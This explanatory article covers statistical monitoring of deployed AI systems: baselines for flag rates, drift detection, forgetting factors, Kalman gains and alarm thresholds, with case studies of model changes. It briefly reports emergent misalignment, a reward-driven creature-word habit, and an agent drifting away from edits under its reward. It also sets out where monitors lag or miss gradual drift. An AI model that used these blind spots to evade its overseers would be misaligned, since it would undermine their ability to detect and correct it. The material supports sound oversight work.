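# Keeping an overseer's statistical model of an AI system current as the system drifts

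## What does an overseer's statistical model hold, and why does it go out of date?

Organizations usually keep measuring an AI system after they deploy it. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses the word "monitoring" for any such measurement, continuous or not. In most monitoring, an overseer compares the system's behavior with a statistical model of how it behaves when nothing is wrong. This model is often very simple, and it is built from past observations. If the system has changed since then, the model describes how it used to behave.

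*Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) traces the statistical tools for this problem to industrial quality control in the 1920s and 1930s. Their use on AI is less settled. At the institute's three workshops in 2025, practitioners asked how to set a baseline and how large a deviation should trigger a review. Rao and colleagues list drift detection among the open difficulties.

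### The score, the baseline and an example

An overseer is the person, team or program that watches an AI system's behavior and acts on what it finds. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) proposes recording each completed interaction as the prompt or context, the response, and any feedback from a user or tool. The overseer computes one number from this record, called the monitored score. It might be a calibration error, a correction by a human, or 1 for a suspicious session and 0 for any other. The overseer compares new scores with a baseline, which describes normal behavior. For a score of 0 or 1, the baseline can be as small as a single rate and the number of sessions behind it, which determines how far to trust the rate.

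Suppose an agent handles one session after another, and a checker (often another language model) flags or passes each session when it ends. The checker normally flags 1% of sessions, but at some unknown moment the rate may rise to 2%. Whatever the checker is flagging would then be twice as common, yet 98 sessions in 100 would still pass, so someone reading a handful of transcripts would be unlikely to notice the change.

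Real rates can be far lower. IT Brief Australia reports that OpenAI ran a monitor of this kind on its internal coding agents for five months, covering tens of millions of trajectories. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate-severity alerts, many because staff were deliberately provoking the system. That is a rate of at most about one in 10,000. An overseer needs at least a hundred times as many sessions to measure a rate that low with the same relative precision as a 1% rate.

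### Causes and shapes of drift

Drift is any change over time in the distribution of the monitored score. The most obvious cause is a developer changing the weights, by fine-tuning the model or swapping in a new version. A system that keeps learning from use also changes its weights, but there is no release date to show when. An agent with frozen weights can also drift as it accumulates context, such as notes in a memory file, a longer history, and documents that influence later answers. Xie also counts changes to the parts around the model, such as the retrieval system, the tools and the refusal policy.

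The mix of tasks users bring can also change while the agent stays the same. Suppose the checker flags 0.5% of coding sessions and 3% of web-browsing sessions. With 80% coding and 20% browsing, the overall rate is 1%. If the mix moves to 40% coding and 60% browsing, the overall rate doubles to 2%, the rise the overseer fears, even though the agent behaves as before on both kinds of task. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, show the same effect in simulated classifiers. When they cut the share of positive cases from 50% to 5%, F1, a common measure of accuracy, fell by 0.49, although the error rates within each class changed by no more than 0.01.

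Their remedy is to monitor each class separately, which for the agent would mean one flag rate for coding and another for browsing. This needs more data. When the share of positives that the classifier caught fell by 0.2 in their simulations, the alarm went off in 85% of runs with about 250 positives after the change, but in only 19% of runs with about 25.

Drift also varies in shape, and the shape determines how useful old observations still are. Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, distinguish four kinds of transition. In a sudden transition, the new distribution replaces the old one all at once, as when a developer replaces a model overnight. Observations from before the change are then misleading, while all those made since are equally useful. A gradual transition mixes the two distributions, with the new one taking a growing share, much as a staged rollout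 would send more and more traffic to a new version. An incremental transition passes through intermediate states. Gradual and incremental transitions both look like a ramp on a graph of the flag rate, and observations lose value bit by bit along it. In recurrent drift, an earlier distribution comes back, as when weekday users return on Monday and last week's data become useful again. Statisticians also model random wandering, in which the rate takes small, unpredictable steps up and down with no overall direction. How often deployed systems follow each pattern has to be measured.

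### Why an average of all history lags

The simplest baseline is the unweighted average of every score so far. After 10,000 sessions at a 1% flag rate, the record holds about 100 flags. If the rate then rises to 2%, the next 1,000 sessions add about 20 more, which brings the average to about 1.09% (120/11,000).

That figure is nearly useless as a sign of change, because over 11,000 sessions chance alone typically moves the average by about 0.1 percentage points. The last 1,000 sessions contain a fairly clear signal, but the average hides it by including 10,000 earlier sessions that no longer apply. Those last 1,000 have 20 flags, where 10 would be expected at the old rate, and a steady 1% rate produces 20 or more in only about one in 300 blocks of that size.

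The average corrects slowly as more sessions come in. It reaches 1.5%, the halfway point, after 10,000 sessions at the new rate, and 1.9% after 90,000. The lag also grows with the number of sessions recorded before the change. If the change had come after 100,000 quiet sessions, the average would have taken another 100,000 sessions to reach the halfway point.

Equal weighting is still the right choice if nothing changes, because every session is then equally informative about the same rate. It "assumes an unchanging world", as Prati and de Faria put it. An overseer who doubts this assumption has to give up some precision by reducing the weight of old sessions, dropping them past a certain age, or looking for the point at which they stopped applying.

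### Estimating the rate and raising an alarm

How much to give up depends on what the overseer wants the model for. It may want to estimate the current flag rate, or to detect a change in the rate that somebody should investigate. Khan and Sadaoui make a related distinction between passive methods, which update with every observation and never declare a change, and active methods, which look for a change and adapt when they find one. An overseer that uses only passive methods may accurately estimate the flag rate at 2% without anyone learning that it used to be 1%.

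One setting rarely works for both estimating a rate and detecting a change in it. To know a 1% rate to within about 0.1 percentage points, the overseer must average about 10,000 sessions, and after a sudden change, that average takes another 10,000 sessions to stop including the old behavior. An alarm can use a much shorter and noisier average because it only has to distinguish 2% from 1%. It also needs a fixed baseline, because a baseline that adapts as fast as the recent rate would rise with it and hide the change.

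Ross, Adams and colleagues (2012), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts for Detecting Concept Drift*, keep two estimates of the rate of 1s in a 0/1 stream, which in their case records a classifier's errors. The slow estimate is the plain average of all observations so far. It lags behind changes, so it is a poor estimate of the current rate but a useful record of the rate before the change. The fast estimate adds 0.2 times each new observation to 0.8 times the previous estimate. The method raises an alarm when the fast estimate exceeds the slow one by a set number of standard deviations.

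The fast estimate is useful only for the alarm, because with those weights it has the variance of an average of only nine observations. Applied to the agent's 1% flag rate, its typical error would be about 3.3 percentage points, and a single flag would push it above 20%. Ross and colleagues were mostly watching for abrupt changes in a classifier's error rate. An overseer of rarer events would want to give older observations more weight, even for the alarm.

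### False alarms and delay

In Xie's general form, an alarm rule computes a statistic from all the scores so far and raises an alarm the first time that statistic exceeds a threshold. The rule can fail by raising an alarm when nothing has changed or by detecting a change late. The average run length is the expected number of observations before a false alarm when nothing has changed. The detection delay is the number of observations between a change and the alarm it causes.

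An alarm is hard to interpret unless you know how often the detector gives false alarms. Ross and colleagues imagine a detector that reports five changes in 500 observations. All five may well be noise if it gives a false alarm every 100 observations on average, but most are probably real if it gives one every 5,000.

Suppose the agent's overseer uses a crude rule that counts flags in consecutive blocks of 1,000 sessions and raises an alarm when a block's count reaches some minimum. If sessions are independent and the change happens at the start of a block, the binomial distribution gives the following approximate values.

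| Flags needed in a block of 1,000 | Average run length at 1% | Average delay after a rise to 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 12,000 sessions | 1,100 sessions |
| 20 | 300,000 sessions | 1,900 sessions |
| 25 | 24 million sessions | 6,500 sessions |

Only the threshold differs between rows. With a higher threshold, fewer blocks reach it by chance at a 1% rate, so there are fewer false alarms. Fewer blocks also reach it at a 2% rate, since those average only 20 flags, so detection takes longer. Raising the threshold from 15 flags to 20 makes false alarms 25 times rarer while not quite doubling the delay. With the best procedures, delay grows only with the logarithm of the average run length, a limit that Halme and Koivunen state formally.

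Both numbers are averages. A rule with an average run length of 300,000 sessions still has about a 9% chance of a false alarm in its first 30,000. Delay depends on when the change comes, and *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, notes that no procedure has the shortest delay for every possible moment of change. Lorden therefore judged procedures by their worst-case delay.

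### When observations depend on one another

The table depends on sessions being independent, the assumption that a deployed language model is most likely to break. Xie's article, an argument without experiments, treats such a model as a dependent process. Users adapt their next prompt to the last answer, and tools and retrieved documents feed earlier outputs back in, so each response depends on the whole history as well as the current prompt. Many standard guarantees need at least exchangeability, meaning that any ordering of the observations would be equally probable, and Xie finds even that hard to justify for deployed language models.

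As a simple example, suppose a user whose task fails retries it three times, and the checker flags all four attempts, so that flags come in groups of four. The overall rate is still 1%, and a block of 1,000 sessions still holds 10 flags on average, but the typical deviation from 10 doubles from about 3 to about 6. A block now reaches 20 flags whenever it contains at least five groups, which happens about 11% of the time. The rule that had an average run length of 300,000 sessions now gives a false alarm roughly every 9,000 sessions. Estimates of the flag rate also become less precise, because 10,000 sessions now carry only as much information as 2,500 independent ones.

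Less regular correlation between neighboring scores has the same effect. If the correlation is φ from one session to the next and fades geometrically with distance, the variance of a long average grows by a factor of (1 + φ)/(1 − φ) compared with independent scores. That factor is 3 when φ is 0.5. *A communication-efficient, online changepoint detection method for monitoring distributed sensor networks* (2024) reports testing a detector, built for independent data, on correlated noise. Without adjustment, the detector always raised an alarm, so it could not detect anything. The suggested fix for strong correlation is to model the dependence first, then monitor what the model leaves unexplained.

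That repair may only partly work on real data. Prati and de Faria set alarm thresholds on shuffled records of an electricity market and of airline flights, then ran the detectors on the same kind of data in its original order. With no change injected, between 68% and 99% of runs ended in a false alarm. On the electricity data, correcting for dependence cut one detector's false-alarm rate from 99% to between 22% and 25%, but it also cut the share of injected changes the detector caught from over 90% to between 9% and 29%. Prati and de Faria attribute the remaining alarms to real drift in the records.

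Drift and dependence are hard to distinguish. *Concept-drifting Data Streams are Time Series; The Case for Continuous Adaptation* (2018) proves that drift makes a stream dependent, so a run of recent flags is a reason to expect more. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *A Remark on Concept Drift for Dependent Data*, conclude that the usual definitions of drift need major changes when observations depend on each other. Xie suggests looking for a change in the distribution of the score given everything that came before it. Under that definition, a burst of retries is normal if retries have always come in bursts, and a change in how they cluster counts as drift even if the overall rate stays at 1%. After an alarm signals such a change, the overseer may have to suspend guarantees calibrated on the old behavior and rebuild them from new observations.

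## How often do deployed AI systems change, and in what pattern?

Providers rarely publish a full record of the changes they make to a deployed system. Most counts of these changes therefore come from outsiders who repeatedly query the same endpoint (the address where other software can access a provider's model) and test whether the answers have shifted. For finished products such as coding agents, the evidence consists of a few accounts by their developers.

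### Tracking log probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and computes a probability for every possible token before choosing one. Some providers return the logarithms of the highest probabilities along with the text. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record these log probabilities.

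The numbers vary between identical requests even when nobody has changed anything, because providers process requests in batches with other users' traffic and on different hardware. The method therefore compares averages. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the average log probabilities of token i in an earlier and a later set of responses, the statistic is

S = (1/n) Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|,

where the sum runs over the n tokens that appear in either set. An S of 1.0 means that the tokens' probabilities have changed by a factor of about 2.7 on average. In laboratory tests on 290 altered versions of five small models, a comparison with an altered model gave a higher S than a comparison of the original with itself about 92% of the time. This probability is the method's AUC, a standard measure of how well a detector separates two cases. A year of hourly checks would cost 14 cents at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. A test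 based on exam questions scored 88% and would cost $332.

The low cost let Chauvin and colleagues query 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. Each hour, they computed S between the latest 24 responses and the 24 before those, roughly comparing the past day with the day before. Some endpoints are much noisier than others, so they also kept a running mean and standard deviation of S over a window of 100 samples, about four days. They counted a change only when S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its running mean.

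Over a combined 42.8 years of observation, 29 endpoints showed 37 suspected changes. That is 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, or one every 14 months. Rates differed between providers, from 2.2 a year at Fireworks to zero on 19 OpenAI endpoints. The OpenAI figure covers only 6.9 endpoint-years, so it is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4 a year. All but three of the suspected changes affected models with published weights. Published weights don't guarantee stability, because a provider can still alter the software, hardware or numerical precision it uses to run the model.

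Nobody has confirmed these 37 changes. Two providers declined to give details, though one of them, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. Two others did not reply. Some of the changes may also be harmless. On one endpoint, the returned tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, which probably reflects a superficial change in how the provider splits text into tokens. The figure of 0.86 is the rate of large shifts in the response to one prompt, and an overseer's flag rate might change in only some of those cases.

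### Detecting changes from text alone

Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduces B3IT, a method that detects changes from the output text alone. It relies on border inputs, prompts for which two or more tokens tie as the model's top choice.

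Ties make small changes to a model detectable at low temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model chooses. If the raw scores of the two leading tokens differ by δ, the model picks the higher one with probability 1/(1 + e^(−δ/T)) at temperature T, so a tie gives 50%. Suppose a tiny change to the weights opens a gap of 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the probability rises to 50.25%, a shift no larger than the sampling error of 40,000 responses. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises above 99.99%, and a few responses are enough to notice the change. On a prompt where one token led clearly from the start, the model would give the same answer before and after the change.

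Exact ties should be very rare, but rounding and serving noise produce many. To find them, B3IT sends short random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that get more than one answer, called border inputs. It found at least one on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. The method then collects 50 reference answers to each of five border inputs, and at every later check it compares three new answers to each input against them. On the laboratory benchmark it reached an AUC of 0.9 at $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The best other text-only method reached 0.61 at that price and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88.

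In daily checks of 53 endpoints over 23 days, B3IT found lasting changes on eight. That is 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, but with so few events the true rate could plausibly be from 1 to nearly 5. The rate is higher than in the log-probability study, but the two studies used different endpoints and counting rules, so the difference is weak evidence that changes have become more common. One of the changes B3IT found has outside confirmation. On January 29, 2026, according to its changelog, the provider Together AI began redirecting requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one about twice the size.

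An unchanged name is therefore poor evidence that a system is unchanged. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT in August 2026, its coding product Codex kept the July version, according to *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (OpenAI, 2026). An overseer who kept one baseline for both products would have been averaging two models. In an earlier system card for the same family, OpenAI warns that scores for models it has already launched come from recent snapshots and may differ from those first published.

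### A dated incident

A system's behavior can also change a lot while its weights stay fixed. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that it had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software and instructions around the model.

| Change | Start | Repair | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
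| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 | April 7 | 34 days |
| Bug that kept discarding the agent's earlier reasoning | March 26 | April 10 | 15 days |
| Instruction to write more briefly | April 16 | April 20 | 4 days |

Each of these changes began and ended abruptly, but their combined effect was much less clear-cut. Two of them overlapped for 12 days, none was active for the next six, and the third arrived on the same day as a new model, Claude Opus 4.7. They also affected different groups of users, so the combined effect looked like "broad, inconsistent degradation". An overseer who saw only the overall flag rate might well have mistaken the three abrupt changes for random drift.

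The company gives less exact dates for detection than for onset and repair. It began investigating complaints in early March, but at first could not easily distinguish them from normal variation in user feedback. The bug affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and unrelated internal experiments made it hard to reproduce, so finding and confirming the cause took over a week. A fault this limited is hard to see in an average. If one session in ten goes idle and the fault triples the flag rate in those sessions, the overall rate rises only from 1% to 1.2%. The instruction to write briefly had passed weeks of internal testing before a broader set of evaluations showed a 3% drop on one evaluation.

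Users can sometimes measure a shift in a system's behavior from their own logs. Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 Claude Code sessions, containing 234,760 tool calls, found that the agent had moved from researching before it edited toward editing first (InfoQ, 2026). Anthropic's account describes closely matching symptoms but does not confirm every claim in the audit.

Infrastructure bugs in 2025 went unnoticed for weeks and, at their peak, degraded 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, according to the B3IT paper by Chauvin and colleagues. The log-probability paper lists three times that year when someone changed the instructions given to xAI's model Grok on the social network X. xAI blamed two of the changes on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

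### Training that spreads beyond its target

When developers do change the weights, the effects can extend to prompts unrelated to the training. Since 2025 researchers have used the term emergent misalignment for a harmful version of this, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model give malicious answers to unrelated questions. An overseer who monitors only the trained task would miss it. Log-probability tracking can use a single letter as a test prompt partly because weight changes affect unrelated prompts.

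OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless but unusually clear case of this mechanism in a deployed product. The company's models came to mention goblins and other creatures more and more often. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%, which did not look especially alarming at the time. It rose again with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI traced the increase to an optional "Nerdy" personality. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but two-thirds of the uses of "goblin", so its responses used the word nearly 80 times as often as the rest. In 76% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, the reward used to train the personality favored answers with creature words.

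OpenAI had applied this reward only to responses written under the Nerdy instructions. But as mentions increased in those responses during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in responses written without the instructions. OpenAI suggests that reusing a model's outputs as training examples then amplifies such a habit. Retiring the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026 reduced mentions, but they rose again with the release of GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause.

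On a graph, this looks like a staircase with one downward step, and most of the steps occur at releases. An overseer who reset the baseline at every release would see only the latest step, not the total change, and might dismiss it because even the first step had seemed too small to worry about.

### Products retrained every few hours

The company behind the code editor Cursor continually retrains two of its models on how users respond to them. For Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit, *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) reports that deploying a new version and collecting the data for the next takes 1.5 to 2 hours. For the coding agent Composer, *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours.

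For an overseer, the number of observations per version matters more than the number of hours. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so even a version that lasts two hours produces about 33 million, enough to estimate a new baseline. An agent that handled 1,000 sessions a day and changed every five hours would complete only about 200 sessions per version. If 1% of sessions were flagged, that would be about two flags per version, and the overseer would need data from earlier versions to make useful estimates. If the same agent changed only as often as the endpoints in the log-probability study, it would complete about 420,000 sessions between changes.

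Frequent retraining can also push behavior steadily in one direction. Composer's reward depended partly on the edits it made, with no penalty for code it did not write. Training therefore favored asking the user a clarifying question over attempting a risky edit, and the share of responses with edits fell. Jackson and colleagues write that this share would have dropped "precipitously" without intervention. They noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward, after which the share stabilized.

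Cursor tests each new version before deploying it, but a test for significant regressions may miss a gradual decline because each step is small. If each version made 0.5% fewer edits than the one before, and a new version were deployed every five hours, the edit rate would be 16% lower after a week. Catching this requires comparing the new version with one from well before the decline began.

### How far the evidence establishes each shape

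Sudden change is the best-supported pattern, backed by a provider's changelog and Anthropic's dates. The endpoint counts add less support than they seem to, because the counting rules pick up sudden changes more readily than gradual ones. If log probabilities shift by 2.0 overnight, S reaches 2.0, twice the minimum for a count. If the same shift is spread evenly over 20 days, adjacent daily averages differ by only 0.1 and the rule counts nothing. B3IT keeps a fixed reference, so it could eventually detect slow drift, but a border input collapses to one answer after a very small change, so gradual change would look sudden.

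The Composer case is convincing evidence for the mechanism of incremental drift, but it gives no dates or rates. The importance of incremental drift probably depends on how many developers adopt continual retraining.

One version may replace another gradually wherever developers stage their rollouts, and Anthropic promised more gradual rollouts after its incident. The early stages are hard to detect from outside. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) compares texts by features such as length, sentiment and how predictable they are to an older model. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. For predictability, that gap was 0.365 between an old OpenAI model and its successor. If the successor's share of the text differs by d between two samples, the expected gap is 0.365 × d. With 22,000 texts in each sample, chance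 alone produces a gap above 0.013 about one time in 20, so the smallest difference in share that the test can reliably detect is around 3.5 percentage points or a little more. In the paper's experiments, the test detected differences of 4 and 5 points but missed a difference of 1 point, which would take roughly 280,000 texts in each sample to detect.

Daily and weekly cycles are still mostly an assumption. Chauvin and colleagues suggest that providers may switch to lighter models at peak hours, but their count could not detect this because it used 24-hour averages, which cancel out a daily cycle. Earlier behavior did return after the Claude Code repairs, but not on a regular schedule. There is even less evidence for random wandering, since none of these studies tests for it.

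An overseer therefore has good reason to prepare for abrupt changes and some reason to prepare for slow ones. A developer's release notes can give the date of an abrupt change, but developers did not announce many of the changes that outsiders found, and a slow decline has no single date.

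## How does a forgetting factor weight old observations, and how should it be set?

An overseer who cannot predict when a system will change can let every observation lose weight as it ages. Each new observation multiplies the weight of all earlier ones by the forgetting factor λ, a number between 0 and 1. At λ = 0.999, an observation has lost half its weight after 693 newer ones and 90% after 2,300. *Online Spectral Density Estimation* (2025) describes forgetting factors as the continuous version of a window, which gives recent observations full weight and older ones none.

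### The weighted average

Let xₜ be 1 if the checker flags session t and 0 if it does not. The estimated flag rate after that session is

p̂ₜ = λp̂ₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ)xₜ.

The overseer only needs to store the latest estimate. If that estimate is 1% and λ is 0.999, a flag raises it to 1.099% and a pass lowers it to 0.999%. Substituting the formula into itself shows that a session from k steps ago has weight (1 − λ)λᵏ.

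The formula needs a starting value, whose influence takes a while to fade. Monti, Lorenz and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring the functional connectome 'on-the-fly'*, avoid this problem by keeping a running total of the weights, wₜ = λwₜ₋₁ + 1, and giving each new observation the weight 1/wₜ. The first session then has a weight of 1, the second has about half, and the weight of each new session gradually falls toward 1 − λ. If λ is 1, the estimate is the plain average of all sessions.

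Some authors use "forgetting factor" for the weight on the new observation, which is 1 − λ here. The fast estimate of Ross and colleagues gives each new observation a weight of 0.2, so its λ is 0.8.

### Precision and lag

If sessions are independent and each score has variance r, the variance of the estimate is r times the sum of the squared weights:

(1 − λ)²(1 + λ² + λ⁴ + …) = (1 − λ)²/(1 − λ²) = (1 − λ)/(1 + λ).

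A plain average of n sessions has variance r/n, where r is the variance of a single session. The weighted average has variance r(1 − λ)/(1 + λ), so its effective sample size is (1 + λ)/(1 − λ). For λ = 0.999 that is 1,999 sessions. At a flag rate of 1%, r is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, and the standard error is √(0.0099/1,999), or about 0.22 percentage points. If retries make flags come in groups of four, the effective sample size drops to about 500 and the standard error doubles.

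Many descriptions instead give the memory as 1/(1 − λ), which is 1,000 here. *Finite-Cadence Refresh Equilibria for Streaming Prior-Anchored Ridge* (Singh, 2026) uses both measures, which differ by a factor of nearly two.

This precision comes with lag. Suppose the true rate jumps by δ. After n more sessions, the sessions from before the jump have a combined weight of λⁿ, so the estimate is off by δλⁿ on average. It has absorbed half the jump when λⁿ = ½, which takes ln 2/(−ln λ) sessions, or about 693 for λ = 0.999. If the rate rises from 1% to 2%, the estimate averages 1.5% after 693 sessions and 1.9% after 2,300. A plain average that included 10,000 sessions from before the jump would take 10,000 more sessions to reach 1.5% and 90,000 to reach 1.9%. The weighted average's lag is the same however long the record is.

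| λ | Effective sample size | Standard error at a 1% rate | Sessions to absorb half a jump | Sessions to absorb 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 199 | 0.70 points | 69 | 229 |
| 0.999 | 1,999 | 0.22 points | 693 | 2,301 |
| 0.9999 | 19,999 | 0.07 points | 6,931 | 23,025 |

Cutting the standard error to a tenth makes the lag a hundred times longer.

### Discounted counts

The overseer may want a range of plausible flag rates as well as a single estimate. The usual tool is a Beta distribution, which assigns probabilities to rates between 0 and 1. Its two parameters, a and b, work like counts of flags and passes, and its mean is a/(a + b). To forget, the overseer multiplies both counts by λ before adding the new session:

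a ← λa + xₜ, b ← λb + (1 − xₜ).

As sessions accumulate, the total a + b settles at 1/(1 − λ). With λ = 0.999 and a 1% flag rate, the counts stay around 10 flags and 990 passes.

Discounting can also be defined for other distributions. *Stochastic optimization methods through statistical whitening* (2026) defines it as raising a probability density to a power λ below 1 and rescaling it, which reduces all accumulated information by the same factor. For a Beta distribution, this multiplies a − 1 and b − 1 by λ, so without new data the belief drifts back toward treating every rate as equally likely. The difference matters for rare events, because that starting belief acts like two imaginary sessions, one of them flagged, that never fade. With λ = 0.999, they raise the estimate of a 1% rate to about 1.1%.

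The Beta distribution with 10 flags and 990 passes has a standard deviation of 0.31 percentage points, more than the standard error of 0.22. The extra width is the right allowance for one kind of drift.

### When a fixed factor is optimal

Suppose the true flag rate follows a random walk, taking a small unpredictable step with variance q before each session. The score equals the current rate plus noise with variance r. The Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a hidden quantity through noisy measurements, then has the smallest average squared error of any weighted average of the scores. Its update is

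p̂ₜ = p̂ₜ₋₁ + K(xₜ − p̂ₜ₋₁).

This is the exponentially weighted average with gain K = 1 − λ. The gain is how far the estimate moves toward each new score, as a fraction of the distance between them.

To find the best gain, let P be the variance of the estimate's error after an update. The next random step raises it to M = P + q. The filter sets K = M/(M + r), so it trusts the new score more when the old estimate is less certain, and the update reduces the error variance to (1 − K)M. In the long run this has to equal P again, so M = (1 − K)M + q, which simplifies to M = q/K. Rearranging the formula for the gain gives M = Kr/(1 − K). Setting the two expressions equal gives

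K²/(1 − K) = q/r.

When K is small, it is close to √(q/r), so the best value of 1 − λ is roughly the typical step in the true rate divided by the typical noise in one score.

For the agent with a 1% flag rate, λ = 0.999 is optimal if the rate typically moves by 0.01 percentage points per session. Those steps add up to 0.3 points over 1,000 sessions and 1 point over 10,000, which is as large as the rate itself. If the rate moved only 0.2 points over 10,000 sessions, the best λ would be 0.9998. The overseer can estimate q from past data, but has to subtract the sampling noise first. At 1,000 sessions a day, sampling noise alone typically makes two daily flag rates differ by 0.45 points.

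At the optimal setting, the error variance is Kr, split almost equally between noise and lag. For λ = 0.999, the typical error is 0.31 points, the same as the width of the discounted Beta distribution. That width is correct if the rate wanders at this speed, but too large if the rate is constant.

The gain starts above its long-run value because early estimates are uncertain. *BaRe-Mem* (2026) uses a Kalman gain to help an agent learn how far to trust six other models, and its corrections shrink as evidence accumulates. If q were zero, the gain would keep falling toward zero and the filter would become a plain average.

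A steady trend calls for a different formula. If the rate moves steadily by ν per session, the estimate lags by about ν/(1 − λ), and noise adds a variance of about r(1 − λ)/2. Minimizing the total squared error gives 1 − λ = (4ν²/r)^(1/3), the one-dimensional form of a rule that Singh derives for regression. If the rate climbs from 1% to 2% over 10,000 sessions, the formula gives a λ of about 0.9993 and a lag of 0.14 percentage points.

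### When the rate jumps

The evidence from deployed systems is strongest for abrupt changes, which a fixed forgetting factor handles poorly. Monti and colleagues point out that the best factor is low near a change, when old data mislead, and high in stable periods, when old data help, so any fixed value is a compromise.

Suppose the flag rate jumps by 1 percentage point every 420,000 sessions. At 1,000 sessions a day, that is about as often as the endpoints in the log-probability study changed. The Kalman formula still gives the best fixed factor, because the long-run error of the weighted average depends only on the average variance of the steps. Here q is 0.01²/420,000 and the best λ is about 0.99984.

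With that factor, the estimate takes about 4,500 sessions to move halfway to the new rate after a jump. If the rate has risen to 2%, the estimate is still 0.5 percentage points too low on average at that point. An average restarted at the jump would have no lag, and its typical error by then would be 0.21 points. The fixed factor also wastes data, so just before the next jump its typical error is 0.12 points, compared with 0.02 for the restarted average. The comparison unfairly favors the restarted average, which requires knowing when the jump happened.

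A simpler rule can do much worse. *Distribution-Free One-Pass Learning* (2017) recommends setting 1 − λ to 1/T₀, where T₀ is the period over which the data stay stable, and reports that this agreed with the best settings on its datasets. In the example above, an estimate using this rule would take 291,000 sessions to absorb half a jump, because the rule doesn't account for the size of the jump or the noise in the scores.

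Discounting can also give erratic results when changes are abrupt. *Taming Non-stationary Bandits* (2017) tests discounting in an algorithm that repeatedly chooses among options with changing payoffs. When payoffs changed smoothly, whether slowly or quickly, the losses varied smoothly with the discount factor. In one environment with abrupt changes, the losses peaked at a factor of 0.95, so they were higher than with a factor of 1, which means never forgetting.

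### Factors that adjust themselves

An adaptive forgetting factor falls when old data stop predicting new data and rises again when they start to. Monti, Lorenz and colleagues (2015), in *Streaming regularization parameter selection via stochastic gradient descent*, describe the usual method, which changes the factor a little after each observation:

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ − η ∂C/∂λ.

Here C measures how badly the previous estimate predicted the new score, and η is a small step size. With the squared error C = (xₜ − p̂ₜ₋₁)², the update depends on how p̂ₜ₋₁ would have differed under a slightly larger λ. After the flag rate rises, a larger λ would have kept the estimate lower and made its predictions worse, so the rule reduces λ. In a stable period, a larger λ would have made the estimate less noisy, so the rule gradually raises λ again.

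This works less well for rare flags. When the rate rises from 1% to 2%, the average score moves by 0.01, but the noise in a single score is about 0.1. λ reacts to random flags if η is large and may react too late if η is small. The overseer therefore has to choose η instead of λ, although a poor choice of η may matter less.

In *Adaptive online kernel changepoint detection*, Jiang and Bodenham (2026) extend the method to changes in the whole distribution of a score, such as a change in its spread. Their factor responds to the distance between the new observation and a weighted summary of past ones. The detector outperformed several similar methods in simulations and on real datasets. Its false-alarm rate is harder to guarantee because their theory assumes that the factors are fixed in advance and approach 1 at a certain speed, and they acknowledge that factors learned from data may not do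 so.

One alternative to gradient steps is to estimate q and r from recent data and recompute the Kalman gain. In Singh's tests on 27 simulated settings, this was the strongest of the existing methods that did not know the true drift. *The Hierarchical Adaptive Forgetting Variational Filter* (2018) takes another approach, adding a second Beta distribution that tracks how stable the first one is. With fixed forgetting, the filter's memory covered about five trials. The adaptive version built up a longer memory in stable periods and discarded it after a change.

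When changes are abrupt, research on human learning suggests a formula for how strongly the estimate should react. In *Catecholaminergic Regulation of Learning Rate in a Dynamic Environment*, the weight on the new observation is Ω + (1 − Ω)τ, where Ω is the probability that a change has just happened and τ measures how uncertain the old estimate was. If a change is certain, the new observation gets all the weight and learning starts over. Participants in that study predicted numbers between 0 and 300, so one surprising outcome could be strong evidence of a change. For an overseer, one flag is much weaker evidence, since it only doubles the odds that the rate is 2% rather than 1%.

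### An alarm from two averages

*NEWMA* (Keriven, Garreau and Poli, 2018) keeps a fast and a slow weighted average of the same scores, each with its own forgetting factor, and raises an alarm when the two differ by more than a threshold. Both averages forget old scores, unlike the slow estimate of Ross and colleagues, so the method can keep running through successive changes. It also doesn't need to store transcripts or past scores.

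Suppose the overseer compares two averages, with forgetting factors of 0.999 and 0.9999. The expected gap between them n sessions after a jump of δ is δ(0.9999ⁿ − 0.999ⁿ). If the rate rises from 1% to 2%, the gap peaks at 0.70 percentage points after about 2,560 sessions. When nothing has changed, the gap has a standard deviation of 0.19 points. If the alarm threshold is three standard deviations, the expected gap exceeds it from about 1,100 to 5,500 sessions after the jump. The gap shrinks after its peak because the slow average is also adjusting to the new rate. After 23,000 sessions it is down to 0.10 points, and the alarm is unlikely to catch a change it has missed by then.

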